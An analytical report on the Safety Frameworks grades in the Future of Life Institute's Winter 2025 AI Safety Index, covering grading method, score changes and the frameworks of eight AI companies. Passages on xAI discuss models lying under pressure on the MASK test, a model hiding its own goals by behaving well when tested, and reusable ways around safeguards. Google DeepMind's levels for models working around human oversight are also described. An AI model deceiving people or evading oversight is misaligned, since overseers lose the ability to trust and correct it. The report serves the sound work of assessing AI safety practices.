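# Safety Frameworks grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Winter 2025

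## What did the Index grade, and how were the letters reached?

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, publishes it about twice a year. The third edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), is labelled "Winter 2025" and came out in December 2025. It covers eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. A panel of outside experts gave each company a separate letter grade in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Safety Frameworks domain covers the policy documents in which a company says which severe risks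 from its models it tracks, at what point it will act, and how.

FLI also campaigns on AI. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Whether a company has endorsed that statement counts in the Index's Information Sharing domain. When the European Union released its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, FLI's newsletter called it "A Win for Safe AI in Europe". When the July 2026 edition of the Index came out, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", which Axios quoted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In its two-page summary, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), FLI states that the grades are meant to make safety practices comparable and so put reputational pressure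 on companies. FLI therefore has a stake in the debate, and it chose the reviewers and compiled their evidence, though it did not set the grades.

### What a safety framework is

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) defines safety frameworks as risk management policies meant to keep the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI at an acceptable level. These risks are usually catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of human control over a system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that a framework should justify why the company's practices keep the risk acceptable.

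The panel had safety frameworks from five companies, in versions dated April to September 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. It had nothing comparable from China. Almost every entry on the grading sheet for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud reads "No safety framework publicly found", so their low marks in this domain reflect the lack of a public framework.

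These policies began as voluntary promises, many of them following the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, but they are gaining legal force. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies that sign the EU code must submit a framework to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

### The four indicators

FLI groups the evidence in each domain under headings it calls indicators. The four indicators for Safety Frameworks come from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. SaferAI works from Campos and colleagues' *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which carries over practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

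The risk identification indicator measures whether a company has a sound way of finding out what could go wrong, including risks nobody has listed yet. Anthropic, for instance, names two pressing dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and AI that carries out AI research autonomously. It keeps cyber operations under review and leaves out highly persuasive AI because it considers the capability not yet well enough understood. The indicator also covers risk modelling, which means tracing the steps from a model's abilities to a harm. Meta works backwards from a catastrophic outcome, mapping the causal pathways that could produce it.

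Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would know it had reached that limit. For example, xAI sets a simple, measurable limit: its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

In the scheme behind this indicator, proposed by Campos and colleagues, a developer first defines a risk tolerance, the level of risk it should not exceed. It then uses risk modelling to turn that tolerance into pairs of measurements, each with its own threshold. Each pair consists of a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign that a danger is near, such as a model's score on a certain kind of task, and a key control indicator, which is a measurable sign that the safeguard against that danger works. Under an "if-then" rule, if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. Stelling and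 colleagues add that a company that cannot meet the control threshold should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can.

Suppose, for example, that a developer will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a mass poisoning. The developer estimates through modelling that a model becomes useful to a poisoner once it solves about 60% of a set of laboratory problems, so it sets the risk threshold at 50% to leave a margin. It also estimates that, above that threshold, filters must stop 99.9% of dangerous requests to keep the chance below one in a million. A new model scores 55%, which is over the threshold, but its filters stop only 98% of dangerous requests, so the developer withholds the model until the filters improve.

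Real frameworks contain parts of this. Anthropic's requires a stricter tier of safeguards, ASL-3, for a model that crosses the capability threshold called CBRN-3, but it defines both the threshold and the safeguards mostly in words rather than numbers. xAI's framework sets a numerical threshold, but the grading sheet records no particular safeguard tied to it.

Risk treatment covers safeguards. SaferAI divides them into containment (preventing theft or escape of the model), deployment measures (preventing misuse once people can use it) and assurance (positive evidence that the model is safe). When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the model as having reached its "High" level for biological and chemical risk, so it trained the model to refuse certain requests, ran classifiers that monitor use in real time, and took enforcement action against individual accounts. The indicator also covers ongoing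 checks. Anthropic, for example, repeats its full tests after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of further fine-tuning.

The remaining indicator, risk governance, covers who decides, who may object, who audits, and what the public learns. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient for release. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee can reverse leadership's decision.

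The sheet quotes the matching passages of the EU Code of Practice beside the companies' entries. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For risk tolerance, for example, the sheet quotes a measure under which signatories set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and allow a safety margin. FLI says this mapping provides context and does not determine grades. It also summarised the relevant Chinese rules for each indicator, since Chinese companies work under more state regulation and make fewer voluntary pledges. Both the mapping and the summaries were new in Winter 2025. The Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), put laws from California, New York and Illinois alongside the EU code.

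### Who did the scoring

The independent review panel, not SaferAI, assigned the letters, though the Winter 2025 report is inconsistent about SaferAI's part. According to its methodology chapter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) drew on SaferAI's indicators "while leaving all scoring to the independent reviewers", and the grading sheet credits SaferAI only with the taxonomy and the indicator structure. But the report's overview of the domains credits SaferAI with having conducted the "comprehensive analysis" of the frameworks. The same sentence appeared in the July edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025), and looks like a leftover. FLI had dropped it by Summer 2026.

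SaferAI publishes its own scores, using a different method. Stelling and colleagues break the same four headings into 65 criteria with fixed weights, and give a percentage for each, along with the quotation and reasoning behind it. They look only at the frameworks, while FLI's sheet also contains facts from the technical reports that accompany new models and from a company survey, including Z.ai's answers about its safety staff.

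FLI sent that survey to the companies on 13 October 2025 and gave them until the end of the month. Five replied; Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, gave the sheets to the panel on 10 November, and closed grading on 20 November.

The eight panellists were volunteers. Five are academics who work on machine learning or the safety of AI systems: Stuart Russell (Berkeley), David Krueger (Montreal), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Sharon Li (Wisconsin-Madison) and Tegan Maharaj (HEC Montréal). Jessica Newman directs an AI security initiative at Berkeley, Yi Zeng heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation. FLI says it selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Several have made AI risk their main concern. That is hard to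 avoid when choosing experts, but it probably means the panel expected a lot of the companies.

Not every reviewer graded every domain, but FLI required at least three sets of grades before it published an average. It set no weights for the four indicators, so one reviewer could give the most weight to thresholds and another to governance. Reviewers could add comments, some of which the report quotes, but FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

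### From letters to averages and back

The sheet gave reviewers a scale with absolute standards, so in principle every company could earn an A, or every company could earn an F. The scale is paraphrased below.

| Grade | Value | Meaning in the Safety Frameworks domain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | Comprehensive: clear risk identification, modelling, thresholds, mitigations and governance, with strong accountability |
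| B | 3.0 | Robust: covers the key risks, with defined thresholds and oversight; minor gaps |
| C | 2.0 | Basic: names risk areas and mitigations, but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance |
| D | 1.0 | Weak: vague about risks and mitigations, with responsibility poorly defined |
| F | 0 | No credible framework |

A plus adds 0.3 to a letter's value and a minus subtracts 0.3, so an A+ is worth 4.3 and an A- is worth 3.7. FLI averages the values of the reviewers' letters to get each domain score. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so Safety Frameworks counts for a sixth of it.

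FLI does not explain how it converts averages back into letters, but the rule can be inferred from the published numbers. A company gets the highest letter whose value its average reaches. All 48 domain scores and all eight overall scores in the Winter 2025 report fit this rule. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a B- (2.7) for its 2.65 average in Safety Frameworks, but it got a C+ (2.3).

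How much a difference of 0.05 matters depends on the number of graders, and FLI says only that there were at least three. If one grader changes a grade by a full letter, the average moves by 0.33 with three graders and by 0.17 with six. There were probably six. Letter values come in tenths, so three, five or seven graders cannot produce an average of 2.65. Six is the only even number that reproduces all eight companies' scores under ordinary rounding, provided that the same people graded every company.

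The three leading scores were 2.65 for Anthropic, 2.55 for OpenAI and 2.45 for Google DeepMind. With six reviewers, Anthropic would have received a B- if just one had marked it a step higher, such as a B instead of a B-. If one reviewer had graded OpenAI a full letter higher, its score would have risen to 2.72, past Anthropic and into the B range. The order of the top three therefore means very little. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta, the next company, is much larger at 0.83. Closing it would take five of the six reviewers each marking Google DeepMind a full letter lower.

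Because the individual grades are confidential, readers also cannot tell how much the reviewers agreed. An average of 2.65 could come from six reviewers who gave similar grades or from six who were split between A's and D's.

### What the graders could not see

FLI lists several limits of its method. The evidence is mostly public, and companies control what they make public, so a reviewer often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. FLI cannot verify what companies say about themselves and must assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Outsiders can see little of some important matters, such as safety culture and spending on protecting model weights, which bears directly on risk treatment. FLI also concedes that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting them weight the indicators themselves can make grading less consistent.

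These limits matter a lot in a domain that grades written commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that their own scores will be too low for a company with careful practices but documents that lack detail, and too high for one that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly. They give xAI as an example of the second. Its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the customary report on the model's testing.

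## What grade did each company get, and what moved since July 2025?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for their safety frameworks in Winter 2025, the highest grade given. Meta and xAI got a D+, and the three Chinese developers came last. Four companies got a higher letter grade than in July 2025, and none got a lower one.

The table shows each company's letter grade, with the panel's average score in brackets. It also shows which versions of the company's framework the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers for the July and December editions.

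| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Change in score | Framework in Summer | Framework in Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.15) | C+ (2.65) | +0.50 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Same |
| OpenAI | C (2.00) | C+ (2.55) | +0.55 | Version 2, April 2025 | Same |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.50) | C+ (2.45) | +0.95 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Meta | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.62) | +0.12 | Version 1.1 | Same |
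| xAI | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) | 0.00 | Draft, February 2025 | Formal version, August 2025 |
| Z.ai | F (0.00) | D- (0.88) | +0.88 | None | None |
| DeepSeek | F (0.00) | F (0.55) | +0.55 | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in this edition | F (0.55) | n/a | n/a | None |

DeepSeek's score rose by exactly as much as OpenAI's, but DeepSeek kept its F because its score is still below 0.7, the minimum for a D-.

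### Did the grades follow the documents?

Most score changes did not correspond to changes in the companies' frameworks. Only Google DeepMind and xAI replaced their frameworks between the two editions. Google DeepMind's score rose more than any other company's, while xAI's did not change. Anthropic and OpenAI each gained about half a letter grade for documents that the July panel had already graded. DeepSeek gained just as much without having a framework in either edition.

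The Winter edition of the Index dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025, which is almost certainly wrong. The Summer panel finished grading on 9 July, and FLI lists version 1.1 among the documents that panel had. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, dates version 1.1 to 3 February 2025, and Meta (2025) calls it "the first iteration" of the framework in the text itself. The error probably comes from the company's announcement, Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025). A saved copy of that page shows two dates at the top, 3 February and 14 July, and the second is probably when Meta last edited the page.

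Both panels graded the same Meta document, but in the Winter edition FLI calls it "Meta's new safety framework" and lists its publication among the company's recent improvements. Nothing in the record suggests that Meta changed its policy between the two editions, and its score barely moved.

Google DeepMind is the only company whose higher grade plausibly came from a new document. Version 3.0 of its framework added harmful manipulation as a risk and said more about misaligned models, and the reviewers praised both additions. They probably don't explain the whole 0.95 gain, because Anthropic and OpenAI gained about 0.5 with no new text, so something other than the documents was raising the top scores. The reviewers also commended Google DeepMind's early-warning tests, which flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level, but the July panel had already singled out its "alert thresholds",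 which serve the same purpose. For three of the six headings under risk governance, the Winter grading sheet still relied on version 2.0.

Google DeepMind gained roughly 0.4 more than the half letter that Anthropic and OpenAI gained, and version 3.0 might explain that difference. The estimate is rough, but the change in Google DeepMind's position relative to Meta and xAI supports it. All three were tied at 1.50 in July. By November, Google DeepMind was 0.83 ahead of Meta and 0.95 ahead of xAI, and the same panel had graded all three on the same scale.

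By the same comparison, xAI fell further behind the leaders, because its score stayed the same while theirs rose. It had turned a draft into a formal policy, which FLI called a meaningful step, but the reviewers thought that the framework covered too few risks and that its thresholds had no clear effect on decisions about releasing models. xAI still ranked fourth overall in Winter 2025, two places above Meta, but Axios reported that by July 2026 it had dropped to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth.

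### What else changed between the editions

The biggest change was in what the letter grades meant. In July, reviewers graded how confident they were that a framework would prevent a catastrophe. On the Future of Life Institute's July scale, an A meant that the framework "virtually guarantees prevention of catastrophic risks", a B meant high confidence, a C moderate confidence, a D low confidence, and an F very low confidence or no framework. In November, they instead graded how complete and clear the framework was.

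The July and November scales measure quite different things. If a framework names its risks, sets thresholds and says who is responsible, but a reviewer doubts its safeguards would stop a determined attacker, that reviewer should give it a D on the July scale but could reasonably give it a B on the November scale.

A change like this would help detailed documents most and do little for those with little detail. That fits the scores of the five companies with frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher even though their texts had not changed, while Meta's and xAI's scores hardly rose. It also fits the reviewers' comments. Their main complaints in July were that the frameworks covered too few risks and lacked outside oversight. In the Winter edition, they repeated both complaints about frameworks they now graded higher.

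The evidence changed too. For the Summer edition, FLI restricted this domain to the framework documents and excluded model cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. The Winter grading sheet also covered how companies had applied their frameworks, for example that Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its ASL-3 safeguards and that OpenAI had released GPT-5 under the safeguards for its "High" level. This information could have raised both companies' scores even if their policies had not changed. It would not have helped Meta, which, according to its entry, had not updated the documentation of its Llama 4 model to reflect the framework.

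The July reviewers also saw SaferAI's scores, while the Winter reviewers, grading in November, had FLI's written summaries of each framework and no scores. The Summer grading sheet consisted largely of SaferAI's percentages for each criterion as of 24 June 2025. The overall scores were 36% for Anthropic, 34% for OpenAI, 26% for Meta, 22% for Google DeepMind and 19% for xAI. The panel gave Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI the same 1.50, so reviewers did not simply convert the percentages into letters. But a reviewer who sees that the best company scored 36% may well hesitate to give it a B.

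This could be another reason for Google DeepMind's rise. SaferAI had given it 17% for risk identification and 16% for risk governance, compared with 27% and 38% for OpenAI. Without those figures, reviewers may have viewed the framework more favorably even if version 3.0 had changed nothing. The published grades don't show how much of the rise, if any, came from each.

The panel grew from six members to eight, with Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joining all six July reviewers. The newcomers alone are unlikely to account for the higher scores at the top. It is more likely that some of the returning reviewers raised their marks. Suppose that six people graded this domain in November, as the averages suggest, and that both newcomers were among them. If the other four gave OpenAI the same average as in July, 2.00, the newcomers would have had to average 3.65, almost an A-, to bring the score up to 2.55.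 The same calculation for Anthropic also gives 3.65.

The passages from the EU Code of Practice and the summaries of Chinese rules were new to this domain's grading sheet. The EU code probably did not raise scores, because most of the frameworks fall short of its requirements, such as measurable thresholds for every serious risk. The Chinese summaries probably did affect the lowest scores.

The panel did not grade more generously in every domain. In Current Harms, the scores of all five Western companies fell, OpenAI's from 3.00 to 1.77 and Anthropic's from 2.80 to 2.43. This comparison is also imperfect, because FLI had replaced some of the tests in that domain. Still, it suggests that the higher marks for Safety Frameworks came from something specific to that domain, and the new grading scale is the obvious candidate.

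The four headings in this domain stayed the same, but the meaning of the letter grades, the evidence and part of the panel changed. A company's rise from C to C+ is therefore very weak evidence that its framework improved, although FLI says that keeping the indicators stable makes it possible to compare editions. Changes in the gaps between companies are better evidence because each panel graded every company on the same scale, but a gap can also widen when a new scale rewards different things. Judging by these gaps, the only large shift among the published frameworks that probably reflects a real change in a document is the wider gap between Google DeepMind's grade and those of Meta and xAI, and then only in part.

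### The Chinese developers' marks

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework, which was common among Chinese developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. The list includes Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

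Z.ai promised to publish a framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the Summer edition, the Future of Life Institute advised it to "Publish the AI Safety Framework promised at the AI Summit in Seoul", but it had not done so by November 2025. METR counts sixteen original signatories and four later ones. Only twelve frameworks had been published, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had yet to publish one.

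FLI writes that all three Chinese companies "received failing marks", but Z.ai got a D-, which is normally a pass in American grading. The D- is also odd on FLI's own scale, where an F means the company has no credible framework. A reviewer who looked only at published frameworks would have given all three an F. The July panel did so, since an average of 0.00 is possible only if every reviewer who graded the company gave it an F.

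In November, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each received a grade above F from at least one reviewer. With six graders, an average of 0.55 could come from three marks of about a D and three F's, or from a single B+ and five F's. FLI does not explain what earned these marks. The two companies had identical entries on the grading sheet and identical scores, so the reviewers were probably giving both credit for something they share. This was most likely Chinese regulation, which FLI had added to this domain's grading sheet. FLI does report that reviewers commended several practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

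Z.ai scored 0.33 more than the other two, and here the reason is clearer. It had answered FLI's survey, and the grading sheet reported two of its answers:

- It has between 20 and 30 full-time technical staff working on safety, in three teams that handle evaluation, safety and post-training (the further training that shapes a model's behaviour). It preferred not to describe the teams' missions.
- It has a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if safety testing finds that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold.

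The results chapter misreports the second answer, crediting Z.ai with a commitment to "disclosing system prompts to regulators", meaning the hidden instructions that steer a model. The error seems to come from misreading "prompt disclosure" in the grading sheet, which in context plainly means telling the regulator quickly.

Some higher-scoring companies do not have such a policy. According to the same sheet, OpenAI has no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation. But Z.ai has not published its threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous a model would have to be before the company called the regulator, and they have only Z.ai's word that the policy exists. The D- is reasonable for a company that may have a working policy but will not show it to anyone. FLI also seems to assume that Z.ai has a framework internally, since it told Z.ai to "publicize the full safety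 framework" but told DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to establish one first.

Z.ai's rise from 0.00 to 0.88 may not reflect any change at the company either. Z.ai also answered the Summer survey, which asked the same questions, but the July grading sheet for this domain did not include survey answers.

### Do Chinese rules fill the gap?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) partly defends the Chinese companies. In the Summer edition, it called its own method "rather Western-centric" because it rewards companies for regulating themselves and publishing the results, which is much less common in Chinese corporate culture. China already regulates generative AI, so companies there have less reason to make voluntary promises. In the Winter edition, FLI added that it is not obvious whether an American company's own commitments are a better guide to behaviour than Chinese drafts and standards that are not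 yet legally binding.

Under China's 2023 rules, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public must pass a security assessment under government supervision, and can lose access to the market if it breaks the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI faced no comparable check at home when they wrote their frameworks. According to FLI, companies adopt even voluntary Chinese standards to get through official assessments.

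China's binding rules mostly deal with risks other than the severe ones that safety frameworks exist to manage. According to FLI's own summary, no binding national rule or standard explicitly addresses these frontier AI risks. An early 2024 draft of the standard that companies use to prepare for the security assessment mentioned them, but the later draft that FLI described in July 2025 omitted them. Shanghai and Shenzhen have binding local rules for high-risk AI, but these do not apply to the three companies, which come under Beijing (Z.ai) and Zhejiang province (DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud).

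The closest Chinese equivalent to a safety framework is a voluntary national standard on AI risk management, GB/T 46347-2025. Organisations that follow it identify risks, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, plan a response, and assign responsibility to senior leaders. Those steps match the Index's four indicators quite closely, and the standard's list of risks includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as loss of control. A company that followed it would have much of what a good framework contains. However, the standard describes what an organisation should be able to do. It does not set the level of danger at which a particular company must stop, or require the company to publish anything.

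Chinese regulation is a good reason not to treat an F as proof that a company does no safety work. It is a weaker reason to raise the grade, because this domain covers published frameworks, and it is weakest for Z.ai, which had made the same voluntary promise as its Western competitors.

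## What did the panel find wrong with the published frameworks?

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the reviewers' main criticisms of the five published frameworks were that most thresholds are vague, the range of risks is narrow and the safeguards lack detail. They also wanted more outside oversight and worried that senior leaders make the final decisions. They considered the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the most structured, but most of the criticism applies to those three as well.

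FLI wrote both the results chapter, which reports these views, and the grading sheet the panel worked from, and the two overlap. For example, the sheet describes OpenAI's safeguards as "illustrative examples", and the chapter uses the same phrase to describe a fault the panel found. Reviewers could check the frameworks through links in the sheet, but FLI's summaries probably shaped what they noticed.

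The sheet's account of the five frameworks comes down to this:

| Company | Risks covered | Form of the thresholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research | Words, with one partly numerical | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board review |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Words, with one partly numerical | Company leadership; a board committee can reverse it |
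| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment (exploratory) | Words | Internal councils approve response plans |
| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | Words, based on outcomes | An unnamed leadership team |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Two numbers | Not stated |

### Faults that the frameworks share

OpenAI sets two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical", for each risk it tracks, and defines nearly all of them in words rather than numbers. The exception is the Critical level for AI that improves itself. Stelling and colleagues report that a model reaches this level if it produces an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Elsewhere, companies tend to use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful. Two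 people can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has met such a threshold, so an outsider can rarely show that a company ignored it.

Anthropic explains that it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons. It keeps a list of specific capabilities that worry it, which it shares only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The uncertainty is real, since nobody has established which test score corresponds to a given rise in the chance of an attack. But because the list is private, the public can't check whether Anthropic acted on it. FLI advised the company to replace its loosely defined criteria with numbers tied to risk. It also told Google DeepMind to make its cyber thresholds reflect "volume-based risk", presumably because a model that helps only a little with each attack can still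 do great damage if thousands of attackers use it.

OpenAI and xAI put numbers on catastrophic harm but don't state what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI's threshold is more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues found no company that states an acceptable probability.

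The EU Code of Practice names four risks that its signatories must always consider: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind is the only company that covers all four, and the panel praised its additions on manipulation and misalignment, though FLI attributes the praise to "the reviewer", so it may have come from one person. The same passage commends Google DeepMind's early-warning tests. In an example from the grading sheet, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels but set off the alert for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards.

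The misalignment part of Google DeepMind's framework is much less detailed. It has two levels for "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work around human oversight. Google DeepMind proposes automated monitoring for the lower level and is still researching what to do about the higher one.

The panel also complained that most frameworks leave out systemic and societal risks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, also describes frameworks as focusing on CBRN, cyber and autonomous behaviour. This focus is partly deliberate, since companies wrote these policies to address catastrophes, not every harm that AI can do. A better objection is that they seldom justify what they omit. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria for including a risk, such as that the harm must be new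 and irreversible, but do not explain why the excluded risks fail to meet them.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind illustrate the panel's complaint about safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 tier calls for Anthropic to attack its own defences and fix weaknesses quickly, among other measures, but the sheet describes these as broad outcomes without measurable procedures. Anthropic had not yet defined the next tier, ASL-4. For protecting model weights, Google DeepMind refers to security levels from the research organisation RAND, which rank defences by how capable an attacker they must withstand. Google DeepMind does not list the defences because it expects them to "evolve substantially".

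That reason is convincing for security, because attackers adapt and an auditor can test a company more usefully against a fixed target than against an outdated list. Stelling and colleagues give Google DeepMind 75% for the clarity of its security targets and OpenAI 10%. The reason is less convincing for safeguards against misuse, where Google DeepMind describes only what its measures "may include".

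FLI singles out Anthropic for praise on outside oversight. Anthropic invites expert input, promises to notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, and provides for independent audits. But FLI overstates the difference when it writes that "only Anthropic" among the American and British companies has explicit commitments of this kind. Its own grading sheet records that OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its tests and requires independent security audits for models at the High level, and that Google DeepMind will share information with governments when a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI's audit provisions are also firmer than Anthropic's, because the sheet lists them as a requirement, while it lists independent checks among Anthropic's recommended methods.

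Anthropic's advantage in governance is clearer elsewhere. It has a named officer responsible for the policy and anonymous channels for reporting breaches, and a third party reviews about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. Stelling and colleagues scored it 75% for having such an officer, while the median company got 0%.

The reviewers worried that the people who decide on a release also answer for the company's commercial success. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the internal safety group, though a board committee can step in. At Google DeepMind, several councils review the response when a model triggers an alert, but the panel could not tell what expertise the councils have or whether any could halt a release against executives' wishes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. FLI reports no criticism of that arrangement,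 perhaps because the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust review the decision before it takes effect.

### xAI's two numbers

The panel wanted measurable thresholds, but it gave xAI the lowest mark of the five companies even though xAI's thresholds were the most measurable. xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

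FLI reports that the panel found xAI's framework narrow in coverage and its thresholds without clear influence on deployment. According to the grading sheet, neither of the two numerical thresholds is tied to a threat scenario or a particular safeguard. xAI mentions safety training, system prompts and filters, but does not say which it would strengthen, or how, if a model failed.

This criticism is a little harsh on xAI's biology threshold. xAI identifies five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, from planning an attack to carrying out laboratory methods, and uses filters to block detailed help with them. Stelling and colleagues call this the industry's leading example of a published risk model. The answer rate also directly measures how well refusals and filters work. The restricted questions probably cover the same five steps, though xAI does not confirm this.

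xAI gives no argument that a 1-in-20 answer rate is safe. If each restricted question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting through, someone who asked 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, which can increase the risk. The website AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that a user who finds one reliable way around the safeguards can use it every time, however low the average answer rate on a fixed set of questions. It also notes that xAI did not specify whether the limit applies when users try to get around the safeguards, or report whether Grok 4 met it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports answer rates of 0 to 1%, but for a broader set of requests with obvious criminal intent.

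The MASK threshold is much weaker. For each of MASK's 1,000 questions, a tester asks the model about a fact in a situation where lying is useful, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting. The first answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief shown in the second. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

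xAI uses this test for loss of control, on the grounds that deceptive tendencies could make a model harder to control. AI Lab Watch objects that MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model that was hiding such goals would have every reason to behave well in a test. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because evasive answers do not count as dishonest. An earlier model, Grok 2, lied 63% of the time but was honest only 14% of the time, and evasions and similar responses made up the rest.

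Grok 4 scored 43%, under the limit. But six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model the company released anyway. xAI wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. That may be true, but the framework makes no exception for coding models, and xAI did not acknowledge that it had exceeded its own threshold.

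The case strongly supports the panel's view that the numbers do not determine whether xAI deploys a model. The panel probably based that view on the framework's wording alone, since the xAI entries in this domain's grading sheet discuss only Grok 4. The sheet quotes xAI's statement that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", but omits the start of the sentence, which limits this to "a particular modality and/or type of release". xAI gives the example of releasing a model with dangerous cyber skills only to trusted parties, because the model would help defenders more than attackers. This exception is sensible, but it does not fit Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI offered to businesses and, through partners, to ordinary users.

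Outsiders could catch xAI missing its threshold because the threshold was a number and xAI published the result. This is an advantage of xAI's approach, since outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds this way.

The criticism of narrow coverage is also justified. xAI had no threshold for cyberattacks and relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests, arguing that its models were worse at hacking than human professionals. FLI credited xAI with formalising its framework, but the final version was weaker than the February draft in this respect because it dropped the draft's capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's figures for cyber skills.

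### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and asks whether a model could bring one about. One of these is an automated attack that takes over a large company's network even though the company follows the best security practices. In Meta's scenario, an AI carries out the whole attack, for instance to demand a ransom, at far lower cost than services on the black market. Meta then places each model at one of three levels:

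- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant help towards any scenario, so Meta can release it.
- **High:** the model gives significant help but could not "uniquely enable" a scenario, so Meta does not release it.
- **Critical:** the model could uniquely enable at least one complete scenario, so Meta stops development.

The reviewers liked that Meta's framework links thresholds to real-world outcomes, which FLI describes as unique among the companies, and that its risk modelling is relatively clear. They thought that the framework covered too few risks and set the trigger for safeguards too high, and that Meta had not defined who could halt development or how.

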